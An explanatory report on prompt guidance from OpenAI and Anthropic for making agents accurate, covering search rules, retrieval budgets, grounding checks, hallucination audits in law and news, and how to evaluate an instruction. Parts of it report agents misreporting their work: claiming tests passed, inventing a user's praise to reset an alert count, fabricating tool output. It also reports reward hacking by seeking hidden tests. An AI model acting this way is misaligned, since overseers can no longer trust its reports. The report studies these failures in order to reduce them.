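OpenAI and Anthropic tell agents to look facts up instead of relying on memory, to try another approach when a search finds nothing, and to say they checked something only if they did. Tools can make models more accurate, but neither company's guides include figures on how much these instructions further improve accuracy. Anthropic makes the boldest claim, saying that one instruction "nearly eliminated" made-up status reports in its tests of Claude Fable 5.

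### New ways to go wrong

An agent is a model that works in repeated steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program that opens files. Software adds each tool's result to the context, and the model then takes another step or gives its final answer. This process allows errors that a model without tools can't make.

| Failure | Example | Recommended instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Not searching | The agent names a minister who left office last week | Search for anything that may have changed (GPT-5.2) |
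| Stopping too early | It quotes a ticket price without noticing that the page is from last year | Search again if a required fact or date is missing (GPT-5.5) |
| Treating an empty result as proof | It tells a customer she has no order, after searching for a misspelled name | Try one or two other approaches first (GPT-5.4) |
| Describing something it hasn't opened | It explains what a piece of code does, judging by the file's name | Read the file first (current Claude models) |
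| Reporting a check it never made | It writes "all tests pass" without running any | Match each claim to a tool result (Claude Fable 5) |

OpenAI also warns that GPT-5.4 may skip a preliminary lookup because the final step seems obvious. If a customer asks an agent to cancel "my last order," for example, the agent might cancel the one mentioned in the chat without checking for a newer one. A block called "dependency_checks" tells the model to do such lookups first.

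### When to search

Singh and Okcular's sample prompt for a web research agent has the strictest browsing rules. It requires GPT-5.2 to search the web for every request that isn't purely creative, unless the user tells it not to. The prompt also lists cases that always require a search, including prices, laws, office-holders, travel plans, recommendations and any term the model is unsure about. For news, the model must compare each article's date with the date of the event.

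Most of these rules depend on the topic rather than on whether the model is uncertain. This helps because a model that learned a minister's name in training has no indication that the name is outdated after a reshuffle. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that "partial background is exactly what makes an out-of-date answer sound authoritative."

At low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to search and more likely to answer from memory. Anthropic suggests raising the effort for the affected messages or instructing Claude to search for any name that it doesn't confidently recognize or that comes from a fast-moving field such as AI. Under this instruction, at least one query must include the name exactly as the user wrote it. Otherwise the model might "correct" a new product's name to that of an older one and find only pages about the older product.

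Skipping a search may be riskier with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, than with their predecessor. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when Mythos 5.1 is asked factual questions it must answer from memory, it abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones.

Rules that push a model to search can also make it search too often. Singh and Okcular's prompt requires a search whenever the model is "on the fence" about whether one would help. Anthropic advises removing similar wording for Claude Opus 4.6, because "If in doubt, use [tool]" makes that model overuse tools. OpenAI reports that Cursor's instruction to "Be THOROUGH" had helped older models, but on small tasks it made GPT-5 search repeatedly for information it already had. After Cursor softened the wording, GPT-5 became better at choosing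 when to search.

### Retrieval budgets

Under the tightest search limit in OpenAI's guides, written for GPT-5, the model should usually make at most two tool calls and give a quick answer, "even if it might not be fully correct." If it needs more time, it should tell the user what it has found and what is still unresolved.

OpenAI's budget for GPT-5.5 has no fixed number. After one broad search, the model may search again only if:

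- the top results don't answer the main question
- a required fact, date, ID or source is missing
- the user asked for a comparison or a complete list
- it has to read a particular document or record
- the answer would otherwise contain an important unsupported claim.

One prompt tells the agent not to search again to improve its phrasing, add examples or find sources for minor details. A related prompt tells GPT-5.5 to use as few rounds of tool calls as it can without making its answer less correct.

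For research, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 prompt has the model work in three passes. It first lists three to six sub-questions, then searches for each one and follows one or two further leads, and finally resolves contradictions and writes the answer. Another block, "completeness_contract," has the model keep a checklist, mark any item it can't finish as "[blocked]," and name the missing information. If someone asks for the opening years of 20 museums and the agent finds 18, it should mark the other two as blocked instead of guessing.

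A search budget mainly saves time and money, but it may also help accuracy. GPT-5.4's citations became much less reliable when Onweller and colleagues let it search more, though that doesn't show that its answers became less accurate.

### What an empty result means

OpenAI's "empty_result_recovery" block covers searches that return nothing, partial results, or suspiciously little. It suggests trying new wording, broader filters, a different source, or a preliminary lookup, such as finding a customer's account number before searching for their orders. If these fail too, the model should report that it found nothing and list what it tried.

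A simple calculation shows why a second attempt is worthwhile. Suppose half the customers who ask about a refund have one on file, and a search finds an existing record 80% of the time. After one empty search, the chance that a record exists is

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

If a second search also finds nothing, and the two searches miss records for unrelated reasons, the chance is

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 4%.

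The second search has to be different from the first. If the agent misspells the customer's name both times, the chance stays at 17% after the second empty result.

The wording of the answer matters because even 4% is not zero. In its GPT-5.5 guide, OpenAI warns that a lack of evidence "shouldn't automatically become a factual 'no.'" The agent should therefore tell the customer "I couldn't find a refund under your name or order number," which leaves her free to send a receipt. Saying "You haven't had a refund" could end the conversation with a false statement.

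### One question from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a travel company's agent when the Harbor Museum opened. It opened in 1932, but the museum's leaflet lists the year as 1923. The agent's prompt combines several of OpenAI's rules.

1. **Question.** The model may remember a year, but the GPT-5.2 rules require a search because the request isn't creative.
2. **First search.** The agent searches the city archive for "Harbor Museum opening" and gets no results.
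3. **Recovery.** The GPT-5.4 block doesn't let it conclude that no record exists. It looks up the museum's history and learns that the building used to be called Maritime Hall.
4. **Second query.** A search for "Maritime Hall opening" finds the leaflet, which says 1923, and a newspaper report on the opening ceremony from June 1932.
5. **Conflict.** A rule in the GPT-5 guide allows one more round of searches when the evidence conflicts. The agent finds a building permit from 1930.
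6. **Check.** Before answering, the agent confirms that each claim in its draft has a source among the results.
7. **Answer.** "The museum probably opened in 1932. A newspaper reported on the ceremony that June, and the city issued the building permit in 1930. The museum's leaflet says 1923, which may be a misprint."

"Probably" and "may be" mark the agent's own inferences, as the GPT-5.4 rules require. The user also learns about the leaflet and may know something that explains the difference, such as that the collection used to be kept elsewhere.

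The result depends on what the agent happens to find. If the second query had found only the leaflet, the GPT-5.5 budget would have let the agent stop there and answer 1923, because the leaflet answers the question and can be cited. A developer who can't accept that risk could require two independent sources for important facts.

### Accuracy with and without search

The test by Zhao and colleagues is the most useful here because it counted wrong answers as well as right ones. Extra reasoning effort made GPT-5 mini give fewer false answers when it could search, but more when it couldn't.

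According to jc-aiwiki, the 2026 model behind Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. With tools, the share of questions it didn't get right fell by about 13%, from 41.0% to 35.5%. These results don't separate search from other tools, or wrong answers from abstentions. Many exam questions also need difficult reasoning, so search would probably help more with questions about prices or recent events.

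Search can also do harm. Joren and colleagues found that a model may answer wrongly from inadequate results instead of abstaining. None of these tests compared a prompt that requires searching with one that leaves the choice to the model, so the effect of the browsing rules themselves is unknown.

### Reading a file before describing it

For coding, Anthropic's "investigate_before_answering" block begins, "Never speculate about code you have not opened." Claude must read any specific file the user mentions before answering. For example, a file called "send_invoice" might only save a draft, and a model that guessed from the name would wrongly tell the user that customers had received their invoices.

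The block's last sentence forbids claims about code that Claude hasn't investigated "unless you are certain of the correct answer." A model that is wrongly certain could therefore answer without opening the file, and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 sometimes states answers confidently when it is unsure. Opening a file usually takes little time or compute, so a developer could delete the exception. The same rule would suit an agent that answers questions about contracts or medical records.

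### Claims about checks and finished work

Anthropic recommends a longer prompt block for agents that handle payments, account numbers, customer records or figures that other people rely on. Under these instructions, Claude may report a check as done only if it saw a tool result confirming the check in the same session, before acting. Otherwise, it must name the person who told it about the check. It must also say if it skipped a required check or got the result too late.

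Suppose a supplier sends new bank details, and a manager tells the agent that she has phoned the supplier to confirm them. The agent should write on the payment request that the manager said she had confirmed the details by phone, rather than "bank details verified". Whoever releases the money then knows that the only evidence is her word, and can ask who she called and on what number.

The same block tells Claude to base the main version of any report on the figures in the documents on file, even if someone says the documents are out of date. Claude can put other figures in a separate version labeled as a what-if. This protects against fraud and careless edits, but the main version will repeat any mistake in the documents. Anthropic warns that the block "doesn't enforce anything" and wants a person to approve every call to a tool that can move money.

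For long tasks, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* has Claude check each claim in a progress report against a tool result from the session. Claude should include the output if tests fail, say if it skipped a step, and state what it has verified without hedging. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports, even on tasks designed to produce them, but doesn't say how common they were before or how many tasks it ran.

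The instruction still relies on the model to check its own work. Anthropic also recommends having separate agents with fresh contexts check the work, which it says tends to work better than self-critique. Software can check some claims more reliably because it can log every tool call. If an agent reports that the tests passed but the log contains no test run, the software can reject the report.

### How often agents misreport their work

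Anthropic measured how often a model's final report contradicted what the model had done during reinforcement learning training. On tasks that the models shared, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. More recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%. The true rates are probably higher because Anthropic counted only clear contradictions.

Attempts to cheat were far more common. On the tasks given to both Mythos 5.1 and the most recent models, Anthropic flagged each model in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for trying to find answers or hidden tests that the task hadn't supplied, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. An agent that fitted its code to a hidden test could truthfully report that the test passed, so an honest report doesn't always mean the work is sound.

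False reports still happened in ordinary work. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an outside account of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes problems from 886 sessions inside the company. Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. In a rarer case with Fable 5.1, Anthropic asked the model to count consecutive alerts that no person had answered. The model claimed that a user, whose name it made up, had written "well done Claude!" and reset the count.

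When a prompt called for a tool that wasn't available, some older models could make up a command and its output as though it had run. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 avoided hallucinating on 26.0% of such prompts, and the later Claude Mythos Preview on 84.8%. The later model still failed on about one prompt in seven, so it is worth having software confirm that a tool is connected before the agent starts.

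### Where autonomy pulls against accuracy

Developers also want agents to finish a job without constant questions, but some of the wording OpenAI and Anthropic suggest for this conflicts with their advice on accuracy. The GPT-5 guide's "persistence" block tells the model never to stop when it is uncertain and not to ask the user to confirm its assumptions. The model should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, act on it, and document it afterward. The GPT-5.4 rules allow a short question when the model can't look up the missing information.

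Acting on assumptions suits Cursor, where the agent's edits are proposals that users can reject, but it is less suitable for research. Suppose a manager asks for a report on "last year's revenue" at a company whose financial year ends in June. The agent assumes the calendar year and writes 20 pages. If it mentions that assumption only in a note at the end, the manager may copy the wrong figure from the first page.

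OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, which is what the manager needs. But the guide also offers prompts to make the model ask fewer questions, including the rule against unsolicited warnings and disclaimers. Although that rule is about hypothetical risks, a model might also apply it to a sentence saying which year the figures cover.

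Anthropic's autonomy prompt for Fable 5.1 tells Claude that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. Anthropic warns that this can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. A second prompt, meant for use with the first, partly offsets this by telling Claude to check with the user when different readings would lead to materially different work, and to say exactly what it left out and why.

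A developer who uses both kinds of instruction should say which comes first. OpenAI reports that contradictory prompts can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it uses its reasoning to try to reconcile them. Developers can borrow wording from one of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 prompt blocks, which lets users override the defaults for style and initiative but adds that "safety, honesty, privacy, and permission constraints do not yield." Another block tells the model to name the exact missing fact or conflicting source behind any uncertainty. In the revenue report, the model would put a sentence beside the first figure, such as "This covers January to December, because the request didn't say which year to use."

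## How do deployed products apply the guidance, and what errors remain?

Anthropic follows some of its own developer advice in its chat apps, mainly by telling Claude to admit ignorance and flag claims it can't verify. Commercial products often add retrieval, citations, automatic checks and human review, but errors still get through. In a study that began in 2024, two leading legal research tools hallucinated on 17% and 33% of questions. In 2025, journalists found major accuracy problems in 20% of AI answers about the news. Outsiders rarely know which instructions a product was using, so these figures don't show how much the instructions helped.

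### What Anthropic tells Claude in its own apps

Anthropic publishes system prompts for Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps. Its Korean documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026) has the September 1, 2026 version, which is written in English. Most of the prompt's accuracy rules are in one paragraph near the end.

| Rule for Claude Fable 5.1 | Closest advice to developers |
|---|---|
| Say "I don't know" when there is no real basis for a figure, name or fact | Give Claude permission to say it doesn't know (Anthropic) |
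| When stating a web address, figure, name or fact it can't verify, say so | Never make up exact figures or references when uncertain (OpenAI, GPT-5.2) |
| For current events, give the latest information it has, warn that it may be outdated and suggest a web search | Warn that details may have changed (OpenAI, GPT-5.2) |
| Check whether a file the user mentions is really there | Confirm that the information is available before answering (Google, Gemini 3) |
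| Without search, neither confirm nor deny claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify | No close match |

The first two rules distinguish a guess from a memory that Claude can't confirm. If Claude has no idea when a museum opened, it should decline to give a year. If it remembers 1932 but can't look it up, it should give the year and say that it hasn't checked. Like any instruction to abstain when unsure, these rules work only if Claude can tell a memory from something it made up.

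An older, more lenient Claude prompt told Claude to answer questions about very obscure facts and briefly remind users that it might hallucinate, according to PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's System prompt updates* (2025). The reminder did not correct errors such as made-up dates.

Anthropic also asks Fable 5.1 to keep its answers "focused, brief, and concise" and its caveats short. In Giskard's 2025 test, requests for brevity made three earlier Claude models worse at rejecting false claims. Anthropic's wording still allows caveats, but nobody has published a test of whether that prevents the same problem.

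The prompt follows Anthropic's advice on tone more closely. Its accuracy rules plainly describe what Claude does. Commands in capitals, such as "NEVER" and "MUST NOT," appear only in the rules on child safety. The prompt seems out of date in one place compared with the developer guide. It has Claude recommend "encouraging step-by-step reasoning" to users who want prompting tips, but Anthropic now treats that technique as a fallback when thinking is off.

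### A stricter rule for children's medicine

The prompt for Opus 5, another current model, lacks the first two rules in Fable 5.1's prompt, according to Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). The November 9, 2026 version still requires Claude to admit when it isn't certain of something it recalls and to suggest a web search. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. The omission is a little surprising, since Anthropic's assessment found that Opus 5 confidently stated answers it was unsure about.

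The Opus 5 prompt does have a detailed rule for one high-risk subject, over-the-counter medicine for children. Suppose a father asks how much of a fever syrup to give his daughter:

1. If he gives neither her age nor her weight, Claude asks for both.
2. If Claude can search the web, it finds the product's label and confirms it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, a US government database.
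3. Claude reports the dose on the label for her age and weight. If the label has no dose for her, Claude refers him to a doctor or pharmacist.
4. If Claude can't search or can't find the label, it gives no number from memory. It refers him to the dosing chart on the label, a pharmacist or her doctor.

This rule combines several techniques from the guides, including a restriction to one source, a second check and an instruction to abstain. It also gives the reason, which is that a small error can seriously harm an infant or toddler. Most importantly, Claude only has to determine whether it has found the label, which is much easier than determining whether it has recalled the dose correctly. However, the rule applies only when the user explicitly says the medicine is for a child, so the general rules cover questions about adult doses.

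### What the published prompts leave out

Neither prompt tells Claude to copy out quotes, cite a source for each claim or check its draft, but Anthropic may still apply this advice elsewhere in its products. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published version is the one some chats use with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on, where rules about sources would matter most.

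In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) got a hint of what is missing by questioning Fable 5.1. According to its reply, its context also included separate blocks for web search, citations, memory and other features. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but the reply is consistent with Anthropic's account. Willison also points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code or Cowork, its agent for office work.

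Most competitors reveal less about their system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* reported that Google DeepMind and Meta published no system prompts for their leading models, while xAI regularly published Grok's in full.

### What xAI tells Grok

xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorized change had led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated replies on X. The prompts told Grok to be "extremely skeptical," according to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, a repost of an article from The Verge. That is a general attitude. Unlike a rule such as "say when you can't verify a figure," it gives the model no particular case to look out for, and it could make Grok doubt a reliable source as easily as a bad one.

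By July 2025, Grok 4's prompt had more specific rules for controversial questions that need a search. Grok had to look for sources representing all sides and treat opinions in the media as biased. It could make politically incorrect claims only if it had good evidence for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rules for conflicting sources contain no assumption that any type of source is biased.

Another rule contradicts the usual advice to trust retrieved text over memory. That month, when users asked Grok for its surname, it answered "Hitler," which it had picked up from posts about its own earlier failures. Willison (2025) reports that xAI responded with a rule that, for questions about Grok's identity or behavior, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted." Grok should instead rely on its own knowledge and avoid searching. The rule makes sense for the surname question because the web was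 full of jokes about Grok and xAI could supply the right answer itself.

xAI's published prompts weren't always complete either. When the company explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it partly blamed a line telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison couldn't find that line in the history of the published prompts. xAI still keeps a public collection of Grok prompts on GitHub, and the rules may have changed since 2025.

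### A typical product, layer by layer

Companies that build customer-facing products usually don't rely on a system prompt alone. Suppose a woman who has flown to a funeral asks an airline's assistant whether she can still claim the bereavement discount. The airline requires passengers to apply before they fly. A cautious design would handle her question in five steps.

1. **Retrieval.** Software searches the airline's policies and adds the page on bereavement fares to the context.
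2. **Restricted prompt.** The system prompt tells the model to answer only from that page and to refer her to staff if the page doesn't cover her case.
3. **Citations.** The model links its answer to the sentence about applying before travel. Software confirms that the sentence exists.
4. **Grounding check.** A second model compares the answer with the page and blocks any claim the page doesn't support.
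5. **Human review.** An employee reads the answer before it goes out, or reads only the answers that could cost somebody money.

| Layer | What it can catch | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | A gap in the model's knowledge, such as a recent change of policy | The search returns the page on group discounts |
| Restricted prompt | An answer from memory about another airline's rules | The model adds a deadline that isn't on the page |
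| Citations | A source that doesn't exist | A real source that doesn't support the claim |
| Grounding check | The added deadline | An outdated page, because the answer matches it |
| Human review | The outdated page, if the employee knows the new policy | A plausible mistake that a busy employee doesn't look up |

Products build these layers differently, and many leave some out. Thomson Reuters, whose legal assistant CoCounsel runs on Claude, first wrote its own citation system but found it hard to maintain and turned to Anthropic's Citations feature, as Anthropic reported when it launched the feature.

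### How automatic grounding checks work

Amazon and Microsoft both sell the fourth layer as a service. Amazon's version, the contextual grounding check in Bedrock Guardrails, dates from 2024. It scores each answer separately for grounding in the source and relevance to the question, and blocks answers that fall below the developer's minimum for either. For example, telling the passenger that she has 90 days to claim would be relevant but ungrounded, while telling her that the airline offers bereavement fares would be grounded but wouldn't address her question. Amazon's documentation has described the check as suitable for summaries and single questions but excluded chatbot conversations, which rules out many customer-service products.

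Microsoft's groundedness detection, part of Azure AI Content Safety, marks the parts of an answer that the source doesn't support and can explain why. Later in 2024 Microsoft added a correction feature that rewrites those parts to match the source. This can remove an invented deadline, but if the source is wrong, it can also make a true statement false. In the example of the misprinted museum leaflet, a correction that works as designed would change the right year, 1932, to 1923.

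A grounding check also makes mistakes, and it can block more good answers than bad ones. In the FACTS Grounding comparison by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-5 rejected 68% of the responses that people had marked as failing, but also 27% of those that people had passed. If a product used a check with those error rates, and 50 of every 1,000 answers contained an unsupported claim, the check would stop about 34 of those 50. It would also block about 260 of the 950 good answers, or nearly eight for every bad answer it stopped.

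Amazon's and Microsoft's checks may be much better than that, and a developer can lower the minimum score to let through more good answers, along with more bad ones. But a vendor's catch rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, and the ratio of correct flags to false alarms also depends on how often the model errs.

### Legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known independent audit of such products, tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve legal documents before answering. The researchers wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing the answers. Some were ordinary legal research questions, while others rested on a false premise or involved law that had recently changed.

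An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, and GPT-4, which had no legal database, on 43%. Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial*, gives a third legal tool, Ask Practical Law AI, about the same rate as Lexis+ AI.

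Despite that tie, the two tools differed greatly in usefulness. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave answers without proper support on more than 60%, so it answered at most about 23% accurately. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, about 79% of Lexis+ AI's were accurate, compared with at most about 57% of Ask Practical Law AI's.

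The researchers could see the tools' answers but not their prompts, so they couldn't tell whether the vendors had told the models to abstain or to stay within the retrieved documents. Their results are also old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers seem to have tested outdated versions of the products. Retrieval-based legal tools still hallucinate, though. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the 2025 figures and a 2026 federal appeals case, *United States v. Farris*, as evidence.

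### News answers

Consumer assistants are harder to keep accurate than legal tools because they answer questions on any subject from whatever a web search finds. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a test by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They rated roughly 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

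Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. 20% had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. The 20% figure is the closest to a false-answer rate, since an answer can be true but poorly sourced.

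Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The EBU attributes this largely to poor sourcing. If the four assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall average is a poor guide to any one assistant.

The assistants seem to have improved since an earlier BBC study, but the EBU warns that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The test dates from mid-2025, before Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2, so it probably overstates today's errors.

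A companion toolkit from the EBU sorts the failures into types, including invented links, an overconfident tone, and refusals to answer legitimate news questions. Instructing an assistant to abstain might reduce the first two but increase the third. The journalists tested the assistants as the public uses them and did not compare the same assistant under different instructions.

### Two customer-service bots

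In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$812 in damages, interest and fees. *Where AI hallucinations are actually hurting people* (laoujin, 2026) treats the case as the simplest proof that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

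The Air Canada case is weaker evidence about language models, because Moffatt used the chatbot weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the bot worked. The bot may have been an older system that picked from answers written by staff. Nobody outside the airline knows whether it had instructions about accuracy or could have followed them.

The case shows that a link is a limited safeguard. The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, and Moffatt could have read it, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the airline's website was right and another wrong.

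Cursor's bot failed in a similar way in April 2025. Users of its code editor found that logging in on a second computer logged them out on the first. When one of them wrote to the company, an AI support agent called "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Cursor had no such policy. Some users announced that they were canceling before a founder apologized and traced the logouts to a change in the login system. Cursor then began labeling AI replies to support emails.

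Cursor apparently hasn't published the bot's instructions, so it isn't clear whether they required it to stick to written policies. A grounding check could have blocked the reply if the bot had Cursor's policies in its context, because no document mentioned a one-device limit. But the bot couldn't have given the real explanation, because staff hadn't yet found the bug.

### Invented cases in court filings

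In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side couldn't find the decisions, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin.

Some of the prompts in this incident are public, which is rare. The judge's opinion quotes several of the lawyer's requests, which asked for cases supporting his argument and then for more of them. The guides would recommend telling ChatGPT that it could say it knew of no such case, but none of the quoted requests did so. ChatGPT also had no legal database to search. OpenAI's system prompt for ChatGPT at the time isn't part of the record, and better wording might not have made the brief accurate.

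By November 23, 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports. The number has been falling during 2026:

| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to late November | 117 |

Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. The decline is probably real, but the latest figures are likely to rise as he adds more past decisions. His database listed 1,455 cases in mid-May. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, the November totals imply about 1,600 decisions by mid-May, so he must have added well over 100 of them later.

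The decline is more impressive because more lawyers are using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the survey doesn't cover people without a lawyer, who are involved in most of the cases in the database.

With a few exceptions, the database counts only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those a lawyer corrected before filing. Charlotin doesn't think the number is large, considering how much people use AI.

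The instructions given to the AI for these filings are almost always unknown. In most incidents up to December 2025, the records didn't identify the model, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026). The tools named included ChatGPT, Claude and the AI products of Westlaw and LexisNexis. Invented citations were the most common problem, followed by misrepresented real cases and false quotations.

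People can also pick up an invented case without meaning to use a chatbot. In a dispute reported in November 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited a case that didn't exist. She had apparently taken it from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a *Guardian* article quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Such a user doesn't control the system prompt and may not think of the result as an AI answer. The remaining safeguard is to look up every case before citing it. Free Law Project, where Hicks works, offers free tools for checking cases against real court records. The tools can show that a case is missing, but a lawyer still has to read a case that exists to learn whether it helps or hurts the client.

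### Why these errors can't show what a prompt did

Measuring the effect of an instruction requires running the same model on the same questions with and without it, and none of these audits and incidents includes that comparison. Lexis+ AI hallucinated less than half as often as GPT-4, but it had a legal database, and its vendor may have used different models, prompts and filters. The 26-point gap is the combined effect of all these differences. Charlotin's falling numbers have the same problem, because models, search tools, court penalties and lawyers' habits all changed during the year.

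We can learn even less from incidents, because they come without a count of the correct answers. Suppose a company's bot answers 100,000 questions a month, and an instruction reduces its false answers from 2% to 1%. The instruction prevents 1,000 false answers a month, and 1,000 remain. If one of the remaining errors ends up in court, the public learns that a bot with the recommended prompt failed, but not how many errors the prompt prevented. If the bot had no such prompt, the same error could look like proof that the company should have added one.

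An error made despite a known instruction shows that the instruction doesn't always work, which matters to a company deciding whether to add human review. Anthropic's published prompts are more useful than the incidents for measuring the size of an instruction's effect. Because these prompts don't apply to its API, a developer can give Claude Opus 5 the same questions about children's medicine with and without the dosing rule in the system prompt.

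## How can a team tell whether an instruction helps its own product?

A team can ask the model the same questions with and without the instruction, then count how many false answers the instruction removed, how many it caused and how many correct answers it turned into abstentions. Detecting a small improvement takes hundreds of questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both found that they could shorten prompts for newer models without losing quality, but they measured this on coding tasks. The closest tests of factual accuracy suggest that some instructions still make a large difference.

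### The procedure the guides share

Singh and Okcular describe the procedure most fully, for teams moving to GPT-5.2:

1. Switch to the new model but leave the prompt alone, so that any difference comes from the model.
2. Set the reasoning effort to match the old model.
3. Run the evals to get a baseline. If the results are good, release the product.
4. If something got worse, edit the prompt to fix that problem.
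5. Run the evals again after each small change.

The second step is easy to overlook. GPT-5 reasons at medium effort by default, while GPT-5.2 doesn't reason unless the developer turns reasoning on. If a team never chose a setting, upgrading would turn reasoning off, and the team might then waste days rewriting a prompt that was fine.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* also tells developers to start by running their existing prompts unchanged. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4*, which gives instructions to coding agents, adds a final check that each new block of text is "doing real work instead of adding noise."

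The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI told developers not to treat GPT-5.5 as a drop-in replacement and to begin with the smallest prompt that does the job. A team can follow both pieces of advice by testing the old prompt on the old model, the old prompt on the new model, and a minimal prompt on the new model. Comparing the first two results shows the effect of changing the model, and comparing the last two shows the effect of changing the prompt.

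When a team makes several changes close together, it is hard to tell which one caused a problem. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse, and Anthropic eventually traced this to three changes. One was an instruction to write less, added on April 16, which lowered coding quality in combination with other prompt edits. Anthropic removed it four days later. Each change had affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's evals didn't reproduce the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), the evals were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic has since promised to run broader evals on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to release changes gradually.

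### A worked example with 500 questions

Suppose a travel company's assistant answers questions about museums from a set of documents. Its developers add an instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure, and run 500 questions with and without the instruction. The documents contain the answers to all 500.

| Without the instruction | Right with it | Wrong with it | Abstained with it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
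| Right | 366 | 9 | 25 | 400 |
| Wrong | 8 | 30 | 22 | 60 |
| Abstained | 2 | 3 | 35 | 40 |
| **Total** | 376 | 42 | 82 | 500 |

With the instruction, false answers fell from 60 to 42. Of the original 60, 8 became correct and 22 became abstentions, but 12 answers that hadn't been false became false.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain this. It ignores the 30 questions that the model got wrong both times and the 428 that it never got wrong, and looks only at the 42 that changed. If the instruction had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 is

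*p* = 2 × (chance of 12 or fewer heads in 42 tosses) ≈ 0.008.

That is under 1%, well below the usual 5% cutoff. A quick approximation is (30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) ≈ 7.7, which is above 3.84, the value that corresponds to 5%.

A developer who had only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions. The same fall from 60 to 42 would then give a *p* of about 0.06 and miss the cutoff. Comparing question by question works better because it cancels out differences in difficulty between questions.

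The false-answer rate fell by 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 6.1 points. So the instruction probably helps, but its real effect could be much smaller or larger than 3.6 points.

The same table shows that the model also lost right answers with the instruction. Of the 400 questions it originally got right, it abstained on 25 and answered 9 wrongly. It gained 10 right answers on other questions, for a net loss of 24. McNemar's test on the 34 lost and 10 gained gives a *p* below 0.001, so the evidence for the loss is even stronger than the evidence for the benefit.

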